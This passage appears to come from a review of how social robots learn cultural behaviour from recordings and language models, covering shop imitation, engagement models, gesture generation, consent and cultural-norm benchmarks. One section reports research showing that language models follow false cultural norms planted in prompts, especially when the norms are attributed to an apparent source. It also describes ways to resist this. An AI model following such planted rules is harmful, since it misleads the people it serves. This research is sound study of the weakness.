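The program then paired each customer action with the shopkeeper's next action and trained a predictor on the pairs. For each of the 467 shopkeeper actions, the predictor multiplies how common the action is by how often the customer's current words, position and movement went with it. It treats these clues as independent and chooses the action with the highest result. The robot also copies the shopkeeper's average delay. If a customer walks silently to one of the cameras, for instance, it waits 17 seconds before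 offering help.

Seventeen paid participants each made eight visits to this robot and eight to a simpler one, which copied the shopkeeper's response from the single most similar moment in the recordings. A judge rated 84.8% of the first robot's actions as appropriate, although the software had correctly interpreted only 76.8% of what customers said. Participants also preferred it on all five questions, including whether it behaved suitably for a shopkeeper. On the original recordings, the predictor's choice matched the human shopkeeper's action only 26% of the time, partly because several clusters contained different wordings of the same answer, so a choice that didn't match was often just as good.

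This is strong evidence that a robot can learn a simple service role from recordings, but it provides little information about Japanese service. Everyone spoke English, because better tools existed for analysing English text, and the participants in the test came from the Americas and Europe. The role-players also had instructions not to haggle over the price, which made the visits easier to learn from. But whether and how customers bargain differs between markets, and a robot trained on these visits would not have learned how to respond to haggling.

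The judge found 201 of the robot's 1,281 actions inappropriate. The largest group, 54 actions, came after customers did something that was rare or absent in the recordings, such as comparing two cameras. Speech recognition errors led to another 44, and the robot's lack of memory led to 23, as when it kept offering help to someone who had asked to be left alone. Nine times it said "yes sir" without knowing whether the customer was a man.

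In *Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning*, Ravishankar, Doering and Kanda sorted the mistakes of both robots into six recurring types. The robots moved off without answering, repeated a greeting, talked about one camera while the customer stood at another, said goodbye too early, left in mid-conversation or gave a wrong answer. The early goodbyes often came after a customer thanked the robot for an answer and walked to the next camera. The robot then thanked the customer for coming, and some people left although they had not finished browsing. This could happen very often in a place where customers thank staff after every answer. Human shopkeepers don't make these mistakes, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from them.

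### Why the commonest pattern wins

A predictor that always chooses the most probable action exaggerates how common the majority's behavior was. Suppose shopkeepers approached 60 of 100 silent customers and left the other 40 alone, and nothing in the recorded words or movements distinguishes the two groups. A robot using this predictor would approach all 100. If the shopkeepers judged every customer correctly, the robot would be wrong about 40 of them.

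The program could instead choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, as Lugrin and colleagues did in a demonstration to keep their characters from all behaving alike. The robot would then have a 60% chance of approaching each customer. It would be right for 36 of the 60 who want attention and 16 of the 40 who don't, or 52 of the 100 customers. Choosing at random spreads the mistakes more evenly between the two groups but produces more of them. A better solution is to record whatever the shopkeepers were responding to, which may have been a glance or a slower walk.

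The same thing happens when the program sorts sentences, since it keeps one typical sentence from each cluster and drops the unusual ones. Liu estimates that the robot needs about five examples to learn a behaviour, so it may never learn a courtesy that staff reserve for a rare kind of customer. When customers asked about a feature that the recordings did not cover, the robot usually told them the price, because shopkeepers had talked about the price most. This is merely unhelpful for most customers, but it is worse for people whose needs regularly differ from the majority's.

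The most common pattern may also be one person's habit. For another study, Liu wanted a robot that takes the initiative, and chose a single shopkeeper, an outgoing 54-year-old man who was very interested in cameras. He served nine customers, eight of them men, in 199 usable visits. The resulting robot took the last few turns of the conversation into account and offered more information when the customer fell silent. Users found it more proactive and better overall than the earlier robot. But it learned how to respond to silence from one enthusiastic salesman, and an agent can badly misjudge when to fill a pause, as the cartoon dog did.

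### Judging interest across languages

A robot that takes the initiative has to notice whether the other person is still interested. In *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J*, Funk, Okada and André (2024) studied how well software can judge this across languages. They started with an existing collection of conversations from France, Germany and Britain, in which one person explained a favourite subject to another over a video link. They added 48 conversations in Japanese and 18 in Chinese, all recorded in Japan, for a total of 150 conversations and about 41 hours. Annotators rated how engaged each speaker seemed in every frame of video, on a scale from 0 to 1.

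Funk and colleagues trained models to predict the listener's rating from movements, facial expressions, turn-taking and the other speaker's engagement. A model trained on German speakers had a mean squared error of 0.008 on other German conversations but 0.045 on Japanese ones. A model trained on Japanese speakers had an error of 0.017 on Japanese conversations and about 0.045 on the European ones. Briefly training the European models further on Japanese recordings cut their error on Japanese speakers to about 0.015, slightly lower than that of the model trained on Japanese alone.

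This suggests that a robot maker could adapt a model built elsewhere using a fairly small amount of local data. A single model trained on all four languages had the lowest error on the Japanese conversations, 0.014, but did a little worse on Europeans than a model trained only on them. The tests used only four conversations per language, so small differences mean little.

It is less clear that the models had trouble with Japanese body language, because the Japanese speakers also received higher engagement ratings on average. If one group's ratings are 0.15 higher throughout, a model that interprets every gesture correctly but uses the other group's average as its baseline will have a squared error of 0.0225 from that difference alone. The annotators came from Germany, France, Britain and Japan. If they mostly rated recordings from their own country, some of the gap in ratings could reflect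 differences in how they used the scale.

Other findings do suggest different habits. Smiling correlated more strongly with engagement in the Japanese conversations (0.27) than in the European ones (0.11 to 0.14). The two speakers' engagement also tended to rise and fall together in the Japanese conversations (a correlation of 0.51), while in the European ones the correlation was slightly negative. These comparisons leave out Chinese speakers because nobody had yet rated the engagement in their conversations.

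### Whom to record and who should label

Role-players are convenient because designers can request the behaviour they need. If the robot can't compare two cameras, designers can have ten people ask for a comparison. But real customers are spending their own money, and they do things nobody thought to put in the instructions. Role-players may also act out their idea of a typical customer, which would put a stereotype directly into the data. Actors help to standardise conversations but also affect the results. In CUBE-G, they were told to be as passive as possible, and if the German and Japanese actors understood this differently, that would affect the count of pauses.

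A sensible order is to build the first version from role-play, then correct it with recordings of real customers interacting with the robot, because people treat a robot differently from a person. In Liu's shop, customers usually said "excuse me" to get a human shopkeeper's attention, but many called out their question to the robot from across the room. The robot sometimes came over without answering.

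Students are easy to recruit, and they suited CUBE-G's recordings of first meetings between students. They are a poor substitute for receptionists or care workers, whose manners depend partly on their employer's rules and on experience with difficult visitors. Staff know the job, but they may follow those rules more closely when they are being filmed. Recording several of them over different shifts is better than choosing the most charming one, unless the aim is to copy that person.

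Whether annotators should be local depends on what they have to judge. Anyone can see whether a hand touches an elbow, so the cheapest careful annotator will do. Local annotators have an advantage when the task takes interpretation, such as judging whether a silent listener is attentive or bored. Outsiders are also useful, because they notice things that locals find too ordinary to mention. Rehm suggests having German annotators check the labels on Japanese recordings and vice versa. Designers should keep the two sets of ratings apart at first. If locals rate a moment 0.8 for engagement and outsiders rate it 0.4 (invented numbers), the average of 0.6 matches neither group's view.

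Describing a whole country requires recordings from several sites, as the lingering visitors in the Japanese science museum showed. The Chinese speakers recorded in Japan may not represent China either, since living abroad may have changed how they talk. A hospital that wants a robot for its own entrance hall can record only there, but at different times of day and on different days of the week, to include a wider range of visitors.

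### Consent, pay and control

People behave more naturally when they don't know what researchers are measuring, which makes informed consent difficult. CUBE-G told participants that a well-known consulting company for the car industry was running the study, and it was already filming them as they got acquainted before the supposed task. Someone who believes such a story can agree to being filmed but not to the real use of the film. Researchers who use a cover story should explain the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their recordings before anyone trains a model on them.

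Participants in NoXi+J could agree separately to the use of their recordings within the research project, in publications and teaching, and by outside researchers for non-commercial purposes. All agreed to the first use, and most agreed to the other two. Separate consent is a good model because it lets people help with research without letting strangers have their faces and voices. Because outside use must be non-commercial, a company could not simply train a commercial hotel robot on the recordings.

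Liu imagines a future in which sensors in a chain of shops record hundreds of thousands of encounters within a few months, which would make consent much harder to obtain. Asking every customer to sign a form at the door is impractical, and a notice on the wall secures only weak consent if there is no other shop nearby. Employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. A shop could record only at one marked counter and let staff choose whether to work there, but the collection would be smaller and less representative.

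Payment can also change what people do. CUBE-G's reward depended on the negotiation's outcome, which made participants care about the result but also gave them a reason to bargain harder than they normally would. A flat fee is safer if the aim is to measure manners. However, a flat fee may be unfair to someone like Liu's salesman, because a commercial robot could keep using his sentences and style for years. A payment for continued use would be more appropriate in his case.

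Individual consent gives the recorded group no control over how a robot will portray it. Rehm describes a game that Khaled and colleagues designed to help Māori people stop smoking, and their proposal to develop its content with users. That gives people a say in the product, but not in what happens to recordings of them. A panel from the recorded group could approve each new use of the data, order its deletion and watch the robot before it starts work. The panel would need younger people and recent arrivals as well as respected elders, or it would merely replace the designers' idea of proper manners with that of the group's most established members.

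## Training on one culture's data and checking what was learned

After collecting recordings, developers still have to train a model on them and check whether it learned anything about the culture. The gestures people make while talking are a good example. Some have a set meaning within a culture but a different one elsewhere. A ring made with the thumb and index finger, for instance, means "OK" in many European countries but something different in other places. Other gestures depict an action, point at something or mark the rhythm of speech, and people make them with so little thought that a designer would struggle to write rules for them.

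### Indian speakers and a Pepper robot

In an early attempt in 2022, researchers at the University of Genoa collected 439 online videos of Indian speakers giving talks in English and used software to mark nine points on each speaker's body, from the head to the wrists and hips. To keep differences in build and voice from skewing the model, they rescaled every body by shoulder width and converted every voice to that of one virtual speaker, while keeping the rhythm and melody of the speech.

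Many gestures can go with the same sentence. A model trained only to minimize its average error tends to predict the average of them all, which is hardly any movement. The Genoa group avoided this with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two models trained against each other. The generator turns speech into movement, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated movements from real ones. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator, which a nearly motionless figure would not do. When the researchers removed the discriminator, the movements became very stiff, and without the voice conversion they became far too jerky. Another network added depth to the flat poses, and the researchers mapped the result onto 12 joints of Pepper, a humanoid robot.

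To test whether the learned gestures still had anything Indian about them, 41 Indian and 41 non-Indian participants, the latter mostly Americans, watched an 80-second video of Pepper using them while talking. Everyone also saw Pepper say the same sentences with gestures from its ready-made library and with random movements. The Indian participants rated the learned gestures 0.59 points higher on an 11-point scale than the non-Indian participants did, and also found them significantly more natural. For the other two kinds of gesture, the groups differed by only about half as much, and the non-Indian participants rated the library gestures higher than the Indian participants did.

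Comparing two groups of viewers is sensible because it can detect a cultural difference even if the gestures are mediocre. But the Indian participants also rated random movements about 0.3 points higher, so perhaps half of the 0.59-point difference reflects a more generous use of the scale. Without a second model trained on speakers from another country, it is also unclear whether the Indian viewers preferred Indian gestures. They might have liked Italian ones just as much.

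Both groups rated the ready-made library above the learned gestures. The researchers blame the lack of hand movements and also poor timing, which arose because the robot spoke with its built-in voice while the gestures followed a separate recording. Even so, a hotel in Mumbai deciding from these results alone should choose the library.

### Six languages and harsher judges

For *TED-culture*, Shen and Johal (2025) collected talks in Indonesian, Japanese, German, Italian, French and Turkish. They kept 17.5 of the 60 hours of video, with 183 speakers. Their software estimated the positions of 43 joints, 30 of them in the fingers. However, their NAO robot can only open and close its hands, so most of the finger detail was lost.

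A diffusion model generated the gestures. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded movements in many small steps, and the model learns to remove it. To produce a new gesture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the speech audio and the first four frames of movement.

In a test, 42 participants gave the highest ratings to an older model whose movements were slow and rigid. Shen and Johal's own model ranked in the middle, above the movements of the real speakers. The software probably distorted the speakers' movements when it extracted them from the videos, since people are unlikely to gesture worse than a robot. Shen and Johal also take the low scores as a sign of poor data. A model that imitated such data perfectly would copy the distortions too.

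Seven participants spoke Indonesian as a first or second language. They gave Indonesian clips significantly lower scores for naturalness and for how well the gestures matched the speech, but about the same scores for smoothness. Shen and Johal conclude that people are more critical of gestures in their own language. This is plausible, since someone who understands the words can notice when a gesture falls on the wrong word. But there were only three Indonesian clips per method, and Indonesian made up only 13% of the training data, so the Indonesian gestures may have been worse. Comparing the seven with the other 35 participants on the same clips would help decide between these explanations. If people are more critical of gestures in their own language, a developer who tests a Turkish-speaking robot on people who don't know Turkish will get scores that are too high.

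Another experiment raises doubts about how much the model learned from the words. Shen and Johal gave it the text of French talks, with each word converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Lists made for English worked better than lists made for French. Shen and Johal conclude that the language of the lists matters little to the result. The model may also have hardly used the meaning of the words. If so, it could learn from French talks when to move but not which gesture goes with which idea.

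None of the measures tests whether the Italian gestures look Italian, so a model that produced the same gestures in every language could score well on all of them.

### When one speaker's style looks like culture

A model can seem to have learned a culture when it has only learned to recognise individuals. Suppose a collection has five speakers from each of four countries, and one of the Italians always keeps his left hand in his pocket. A program that memorises the habits and country of all 20 people will name the right country for every new clip of them. For a clip of anyone else, it can only guess, and will be right about a quarter of the time. A model that generates gestures can also mistake one person's habit for a national one, and might make every Italian-speaking robot keep its left hand out of sight.

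Cutting talks into short clips makes the problem worse. A common method is to take five-second clips that start half a second apart, so neighbouring clips share 90% of their content. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the clips for testing, about 96% of the test clips will have an immediate neighbour in the training data.

The remedy is a speaker-disjoint test, which uses only people who do not appear in the training data. The posture network built from the German and Japanese recordings was never tested this way. On a small collection of recorded conversations, the Genoa group's programs recognised people's culture very accurately when the same people appeared in training and testing, but much less accurately when the people were new.

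A speaker-disjoint test needs many speakers, because a few may be unusual by chance. It also can't rule out that the model learned some other difference between the groups. If all the Italians in a collection are teachers and all the Germans are engineers, a model can learn the gestures of teachers and still pass when tested on new Italian teachers.

### How SICAGE learns a cultural signal

*SICAGE* (Gjaci, Sgorbissa and Murino, 2026) centres on the speaker-disjoint test. Its dataset, TED4C-L, contains 106 hours of TED talks (short prepared lectures) from India, Italy, Japan and Turkey, given by 764 speakers, about 190 per country. All the speakers stand, are clearly visible, hold nothing that would affect their gestures and speak their native language, which for the Indian group is Hindi. The dataset again records nine points on the upper body, because fingers are often blurred or out of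 frame.

The system has three parts. The first is trained to identify a speaker's country from five seconds of speech and the transcript. In doing so, it condenses the clip into 512 numbers, which serve as the cultural signal. The second part compresses movement into a sequence of codes drawn from a set of 1,024. The third is a diffusion model that takes the speech, the text, the cultural signal and the previous second of movement, and generates the next four seconds in under 14 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot in conversation.

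The first part could easily learn to recognise speakers, so Gjaci and colleagues added a penalty called Fishr to its training. It uses gradients. A clip's gradient is a list showing, for every adjustable number in the model, in which direction and how strongly a change would reduce the error on that clip. At each training step, the program picks 64 speakers and 16 clips of each. For each speaker *d*, it calculates *v_d*, which measures how much the gradients vary across that speaker's clips. It then averages these values over all 64 speakers to get *v̄*. The penalty is

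P = (1/64) × Σ ‖*v_d* − *v̄*‖²

The penalty is the average squared distance between each speaker's gradient variation and the average gradient variation across speakers. In an invented example, a model has one adjustable number, and three speakers have gradient variations of 2, 2 and 8. The average is 4, the squared distances are 4, 4 and 16, and the penalty is 8. If all three speakers had a value of 4, the penalty would be zero.

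If the model relies on a cue that only one speaker provides, such as an unusual tone of voice, the gradients for that speaker will probably vary differently from everyone else's. The program penalizes this difference, multiplying the penalty by 1,000 and adding it to the ordinary error, so the model does better with cues that work similarly for all speakers. Another term pulls together the signals of clips from the same country, whoever is speaking. The method is indirect, and a low penalty doesn't prove that the signal contains no trace of the individual speaker.

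Gjaci and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which worked less well. They added a second program to identify the speaker from the signal and trained the first part to make it fail.

### What the results show

Before judging the generated gestures, Gjaci and colleagues checked whether a speaker's country could be identified from real gestures. A program given only movement data identified the country correctly about 45% of the time for people it had not been trained on, compared with 25% for guessing. The movements therefore contain a weak pattern that carries over to new people.

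Some of the pattern may come from the filming. The main speaker was visible less consistently in the Japanese videos, which left fewer usable poses. Gjaci and colleagues rotated every figure to be upright and face the front to reduce the effect of camera angles. A program might still learn differences in how speakers are filmed at each country's events.

The table compares versions of the gesture generator, all tested on new speakers. Gesture distance measures how much the generated movements as a whole differ from real ones, in both their average and their variety. Recognisability measures how well a program identifies the country from the generated movements alone. It is given as an F1 score, which is high only if the program finds most of each country's clips and seldom assigns a clip to the wrong country.

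| Version of the generator | Gesture distance (lower is better) | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|
| No separate cultural signal | 1.60 | 43.4% |
| Country label only | 1.63 | 43.7% |
| Learned signal without the Fishr penalty | 1.56 | 43.2% |
| Learned signal trained to hide the speaker | 1.53 | 42.7% |
| Learned signal with the Fishr penalty | 1.03 | 44.6% |

The signal trained with Fishr cut the gesture distance by more than a third, while giving the generator a country label had no effect. Every version of the generator receives the speech as input and can distinguish Hindi from Turkish without a label. The model in the first row therefore still has cultural information, but must infer it from the speech.

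The Fishr version's much better performance is harder to explain. Each version used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and the repeated tests only drew different clips for the same trained model. If Gjaci and colleagues retrained every version several times with different seeds, the gap might shrink or grow. The program that compresses movement had also trained on some of the test speakers, but all the versions use it, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

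Recognisability rose from 43.4% to 44.6% and had little room to rise further, because real speakers' movements score only about 45% on the same measure. The generator had evidently learned most of the recognisable pattern from the speech alone.

Developers should aim to match the recognisability score of real speakers, not exceed it. If a robot's gestures are clearly easier to assign to a country than those of the people it learned from, the robot is exaggerating their differences, which is stereotyping. When Gjaci and colleagues added the Fishr signal to an older generator, recognisability rose from 38.6% to 47.1%. This was two points above the level of real people, a difference that could be chance. The generator's gesture distance was still 7.59, so its movements were easy to assign to a country but not very lifelike. In a third generator, the same signal worsened the gesture distance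 from 2.76 to 4.89, so the benefit also depends on the rest of the system.

With the Fishr signal, recognisability was 52% for the Indian group but only 37% for the Italian group, the lowest of the four, even though Italians are popularly thought to have the most distinctive gestures. The missing fingers may explain this, since many well-known Italian gestures depend on the shape of the hand.

### Twenty viewers and two sample talks

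Gjaci and colleagues also asked 20 people from various cultural backgrounds to rate 32 clips of 30 seconds each. The Fishr version scored 6.16 out of 10 for how well the gestures fitted the culture, and the version without a cultural signal scored 5.81. Real speakers averaged 6.98, so the cultural signal closed about 30% of the gap between generated and real gestures.

This is weak evidence of cultural fit. Participants prepared by watching two short sample talks per culture, so someone who had never been to Turkey could judge only whether a clip resembled those two talks or their existing idea of Turkish people. The clips also had their original sound, so participants knew which culture they were supposed to see. The difference between 6.16 and 5.81 was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but would not be after a strict correction for the seven questions each person answered.

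The ratings by country suggest that the viewers did not know the cultures well enough to judge cultural match. The generated Japanese gestures scored 6.45 for cultural match, and those of real Japanese speakers scored 6.28. The difference is small, but people who know Japan well would be unlikely to rate generated gestures as more Japanese than real ones. For Turkish, the version without a cultural signal scored slightly higher than the Fishr version. Gjaci and colleagues suggest using viewers who know the cultures better.

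### Culture or language?

The part of SICAGE that produces the cultural signal correctly identifies a new speaker's country about 98% of the time. But each of the four groups speaks a different language, so a program that could only tell the languages apart would do just as well. Since real movements reveal the country only 45% of the time, most of what the signal contains has little to do with gestures.

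Gjaci and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to separate culture from language. For some robots, the distinction hardly matters. A robot that speaks Japanese in Japan needs gestures that go with Japanese speech, whatever their origin. The robot also bases its gestures on its own speech, so nobody has to guess the guest's nationality, which is an advantage over a badge table.

This matters more when the robot speaks a language other than the local one. If the robot in Osaka speaks English to visitors, the system has to derive a cultural signal from a language it was never trained on, and nothing ensures that the result will be Japanese. The label "India" is also inconsistent. It meant Indians speaking English in the Genoa group's first dataset and Indians speaking Hindi in the second, and neither covers someone giving a talk in Tamil.

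Two tests would help separate the influences. Developers could record speakers of one language in two places, such as Turkish speakers in Istanbul and Berlin, and check whether a program can tell where people it wasn't trained on were recorded from their movements alone. They could also record bilingual people giving the same talk in both languages. If their gestures change with the language, a robot's gestures should match the language it is speaking, but if they don't, background or personal style matters more.

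Using TED talks also limits the results. The speakers give prepared, mostly rehearsed monologues to large audiences, and Shen and Johal admit that such speakers are unrepresentative and tend to gesture too much. A receptionist speaks in short turns and often has a keyboard or a key card in one hand. The shared format could also make speakers from different countries more alike, in which case the figure for everyday gestures might be higher than 45%. But everyday gestures could also be smaller and harder to tell apart.

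### Reading other people's signals

Robots also have to interpret people's behaviour, and a wrong cultural assumption can reverse their interpretation. In therapy for autistic children, for example, a robot needs to notice when a child loses interest. *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* analysed 25-minute sessions with 17 children in Japan and 19 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13. Robohub describes related work by the same group in which Japanese children moved more when they were highly engaged, while large movements in Serbian children went with disengagement.

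A pooled model, trained on both groups without country labels, would be fitted to contradictory examples. If movement raised engagement by 0.2 in one group and lowered it by 0.2 in the other (invented numbers), and the groups were equally large, the best single rule would ignore movement. Separate models for the two countries could use the cue. But the Serbian model would also classify a Serbian child who fidgets when fascinated as bored, with more confidence than the pooled model.

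*CultureNet* (Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways of training a model to estimate engagement from children's faces. The researchers used videos of 30 children from Asia and Europe, each recorded during one session with a robot. They tested models within one culture and across cultures, both with and without data from the child being assessed. Their own model first learns from both cultures, then adapts to the target culture and the individual child.

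Models trained without data from the target child did poorly overall, but adding a small amount of that child's data improved the estimates significantly. Robohub reports a similar result from the related study, in which, for most of the children, a personalised network did better than a single shared one. This suggests that data from the individual child helps more than data from the child's culture, at least in this group. Autistic children differ widely in how they show interest, so the advantage of individual data might be smaller among hotel guests.

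The therapy robot will meet the same child again, so it makes sense for the developer to test the model on a child whose data helped to train it. A robot at an airport desk mostly meets strangers, so only the speaker-disjoint result counts for that robot. But Rudovic and colleagues took both the training data and the test data for each child from the same session, so the model may have learned that day's lighting or where the child sat. A convincing test would use data from a second session a week later.

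### Facial expressions built from viewers' judgements

Developers can train a robot's facial expressions on what people recognise instead of what people do. *The dual role of culture on signalling and receiving dynamic facial expressions*, Chen's doctoral thesis, used animated faces to identify which facial movements convey which social messages in Western and East Asian cultures. In studies of this kind, a program typically shows random combinations of movements, such as a raised brow with a tightened lip, and viewers name the emotion they see, if any. The movements that often appear when viewers from one culture answer "happy" then make up the happy expression for that culture.

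In 2019 Chen and colleagues gave a social robot facial expressions derived from East Asian data. East Asian participants recognised them more accurately than the robot's existing expressions. Some of the gain may come from basing the expressions on viewers' responses, whatever the viewers' culture. A fairer test would compare these expressions with ones derived from Western viewers by the same method.

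This approach has an advantage over learning from TED talks, because people only have to understand the robot's smile, which needn't match how often or how broadly people in Japan smile. The drawback is that viewers reveal their idea of a happy face, and the easiest expression to recognise may be a caricature. A caricature would hardly matter for a signal such as "I didn't understand you", but it could become tiresome in a care robot that smiles at the same person all day.

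Other experiments suggest that robot faces need less cultural adaptation than this. *The effects of culture and context on perceptions of robotic facial expressions* tested 93 people and found no significant difference between East Asian and Western participants in how well they recognised a robot's expressions, except for fear. The situation in which an expression appeared could outweigh the effect of culture. *Geometric Simplification in Humanoid Robot Facial Design* finds that very simple faces can convey basic emotions across cultures, but that more complex emotions need designs that take the context into account. One simple face is probably enough for a robot that only has to look friendly, puzzled or sorry, and showing an error message on its screen may help people understand it more than adapting its frown for Japanese users.

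### Separate, pooled or conditioned models

A developer with recordings from several cultures can train a separate model for each culture, one pooled model on all the recordings, or one culture-conditioned model. A culture-conditioned model also takes a cultural label or a learned cultural signal as input, and its output changes with that input.

Separate models are easy to understand but need many speakers. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model only has to learn the average size of gestures in a culture. With 10 speakers, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.32 standard deviations (1 divided by the square root of 10). Filming them for longer would not reduce this error, which comes from sampling so few people. A pooled model with plenty of data is off by however much the culture differs from the overall average, so the separate model is better only if that difference is larger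 than 0.32 standard deviations. The threshold falls to 0.18 with about 30 speakers per language, as in TED-Culture, and to 0.07 with the 190 per country in TED4C-L. Real models have to learn much more than an average, so they need more speakers than this calculation suggests.

Pooling data across cultures works well when people express a state such as engagement in roughly the same way. Funk and colleagues got their best engagement estimates for Japanese conversations from a model trained on several languages together. Pooling fails when a cue means different things in different cultures, as body movement did among the Japanese and Serbian children. A pooled model also fits best the group that supplied the most data, so the developer should at least give each culture equal weight in training.

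In theory, culture conditioning combines the strengths of both alternatives, because the model learns how arms move from everyone's data and how each group differs from that group's data. SICAGE's culture signal improved gesture distance for two generators but worsened it for a third, and a plain country label didn't help when the audio input already revealed the language. Conditioning is more promising where the input doesn't reveal the culture, for example when a robot speaks English everywhere or has to interpret people who are silent. Someone then has to supply the label, and the safest label is usually the place where the robot works.

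If a model takes a culture label as input, the developer should also test it on new speakers twice, once with the correct labels and once with the labels swapped. If the results are equally good, the model is not using the label or has learned nothing useful from it, and the developer can leave the label out. If the results are worse with the labels swapped, the label contains real information, but the test cannot show whether that information is about manners, language or the camera.

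Separate models also make it easier to keep promises to the people recorded. If a group withdraws its consent, the developer can delete that group's model without changing the others. Removing the same recordings from a pooled or conditioned model generally requires retraining it.

For most service robots, the best starting point is a pooled model that is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of recordings from the place where the robot will work. The developer should keep the fine-tuned version only if it does better than the pooled one on local people who were not in the recordings. With ten receptionists, that could mean training on eight, testing on the other two, and repeating this with different pairs until all ten have been used for testing. If the improvement comes from only one or two receptionists, the robot has probably learned to imitate individuals rather than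 learned local habits.

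## Taking cultural norms from a language model

Recording local people is slow and covers only the encounters that someone filmed. The training text of a large language model contains descriptions of manners in most countries, so a developer can try to get a robot's norms from the model instead.

The developer first has to connect the model to the robot. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, did this in a simulation with multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each model received the view from the robot's camera, a copy of that view with every object numbered, a task in plain language and a list of 18 permitted actions, such as taking an object, knocking on a door, speaking to someone or waiting. The model returned a sequence of these actions, and the simulator carried them out and sent back a new view, for up to three rounds. In a system like this, the language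 model determines whether the robot speaks, to whom and in what words. Other software turns "go to that person" into movement, so the language model does not control how fast the robot approaches.

Cultural information can enter a language model system in four places. The developer can name a country in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. A retrieval program can search a collection of norms and paste the best matches into the prompt. Fine-tuning on cultural examples changes the model itself. Finally, a second model, called a reward model, can score how appropriate each answer is, which helps to choose among answers or to train the first model. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that training can reinforce biases in the data and treats culture as fixed, while prompting is flexible but often gives inconsistent results.

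### Naming the country

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured how much naming a country helps. Their benchmark, CultureLens, is based on profiles of 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian online reference. A language model split the profiles into 9,261 norms and wrote a short situation for each. In one, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan with several errors, and the Atlas implies that feedback should be indirect. Three fairly small models then gave free-form advice, and two other models judged whether the advice agreed with the Atlas.

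| Information in the prompt besides the situation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and the true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and a false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the advice suited Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points better than it suited other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. A robot whose prompt doesn't mention its location will therefore tend to follow the norms of English-speaking countries.

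The same models were right 76% to 87% of the time when they were told the country and only had to choose between two options. A robot usually has to come up with its own behaviour, so multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge overstate how well prepared models are.

### When the prompt states a false norm

All three models did worse with a false norm in the prompt than with no cultural information. They often failed despite having the relevant knowledge. In situations where Llama had given the right advice from the country's name alone, it gave the right advice only 26% of the time when the prompt contradicted that advice. The figure for Gemma was 18%.

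Arif and colleagues examined how a false norm in the prompt changes the advice inside the models. A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions in the text draw on earlier ones. The researchers left the false norm in the prompt but blocked attention to it. Llama then gave the right advice in 89% of these situations and Gemma in 86%. The models could therefore already produce the right answer, but the stated norm had overridden it. Most of the overriding happened in a few middle layers, where the models took in true norms in the same way.

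How often the models followed a false norm depended mainly on how the prompt presented it. In a sample of situations, Qwen gave the right advice 48% of the time when the prompt simply stated the false norm. The figure was 5% when the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, 86% when the prompt called the norm hearsay, and 91% when the user expressed doubt.

A hotel that lets its robot search the web for local customs takes a considerable risk, because the model may follow a false rule that appears to have a source. The developer could add a warning that each retrieved rule may be false, but the model might then ignore true rules too. It is safer to have local staff check a short list of rules and let the robot use only that list.

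Fine-tuning can make models harder to mislead, but only if the training examples include corrections of false norms. When Arif and colleagues trained the models on good answers for 67 countries, advice based on the country's name alone improved by 5 to 12 points. But when the prompt contained a false norm, the models followed it even more readily than before, and Qwen's share of right answers fell from 41% to 15%. After the researchers added examples in which the answer corrected a false norm, the models gave the right advice 85% to 92% of the time despite a false norm in the prompt. They did equally well on eight countries not in the training data. With a true norm in the prompt, they did 5 to 7 points worse than before any training.

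The training that made the models resist false norms also made them less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the situation, which is a serious drawback for a service robot. If Mrs Christou asks for a form of address that the model doesn't associate with Cyprus, the robot should use it, not correct her. It should also follow the rules a family sets for its own household. Developers who train a robot to resist false norms should test separately whether it still accepts what people say about themselves.

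### Teaching a model to recognise norms in images

A robot also has to judge what it sees. In Japan, a plate decorated with three fish is an acceptable gift, but one with four is unfortunate because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from pairs of images, such as these two plates, that differ only in the detail that determines whether something is culturally acceptable.

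The pairs of images and descriptions are based on written norms for 16 countries from three existing collections. The language model GPT-4o removed norms that an image can't show, such as the use of honorific titles, and wrote descriptions of scenes for the rest. An image generator used these descriptions to make the images for 65% of the final pairs. For another 28%, an editing model changed one detail of a generated image, and the remaining 7% used existing pictures found through searches. After automatic checks, 212 people from the 16 countries judged whether each image matched its description and whether the behaviour was appropriate, inappropriate or neutral in the country concerned. Three people judged each pair. 39% of the pairs passed, which left 3,272.

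The researchers tested 21 models, counting a pair of images as correct only if the model labeled both correctly. Guessing would get 11% of pairs right. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored highest at 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 45.3%. Difficulty interpreting images therefore explains part of the problem, but the model still got more than half of the pairs wrong with written descriptions.

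Yerukola and colleagues then generated about 64,000 training images for norms taken from web pages and had GPT-4o write an explanation for each. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 14.9% to 27.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 19.6% to 26.7%. The smaller model improved by 15 to 25 points in the parts of Asia and Africa where models had done worst, but its score on Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

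No one checked the training images. Most of the test pairs failed the human check even after automatic filtering, so the training set probably contains many errors too, though some pairs failed for reasons that don't affect single images. The fine-tuned models also remained much weaker on retrieved pictures than on generated ones. This matters because a robot's camera records real rooms rather than tidy scenes built around one norm.

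### Training a reward model for manners

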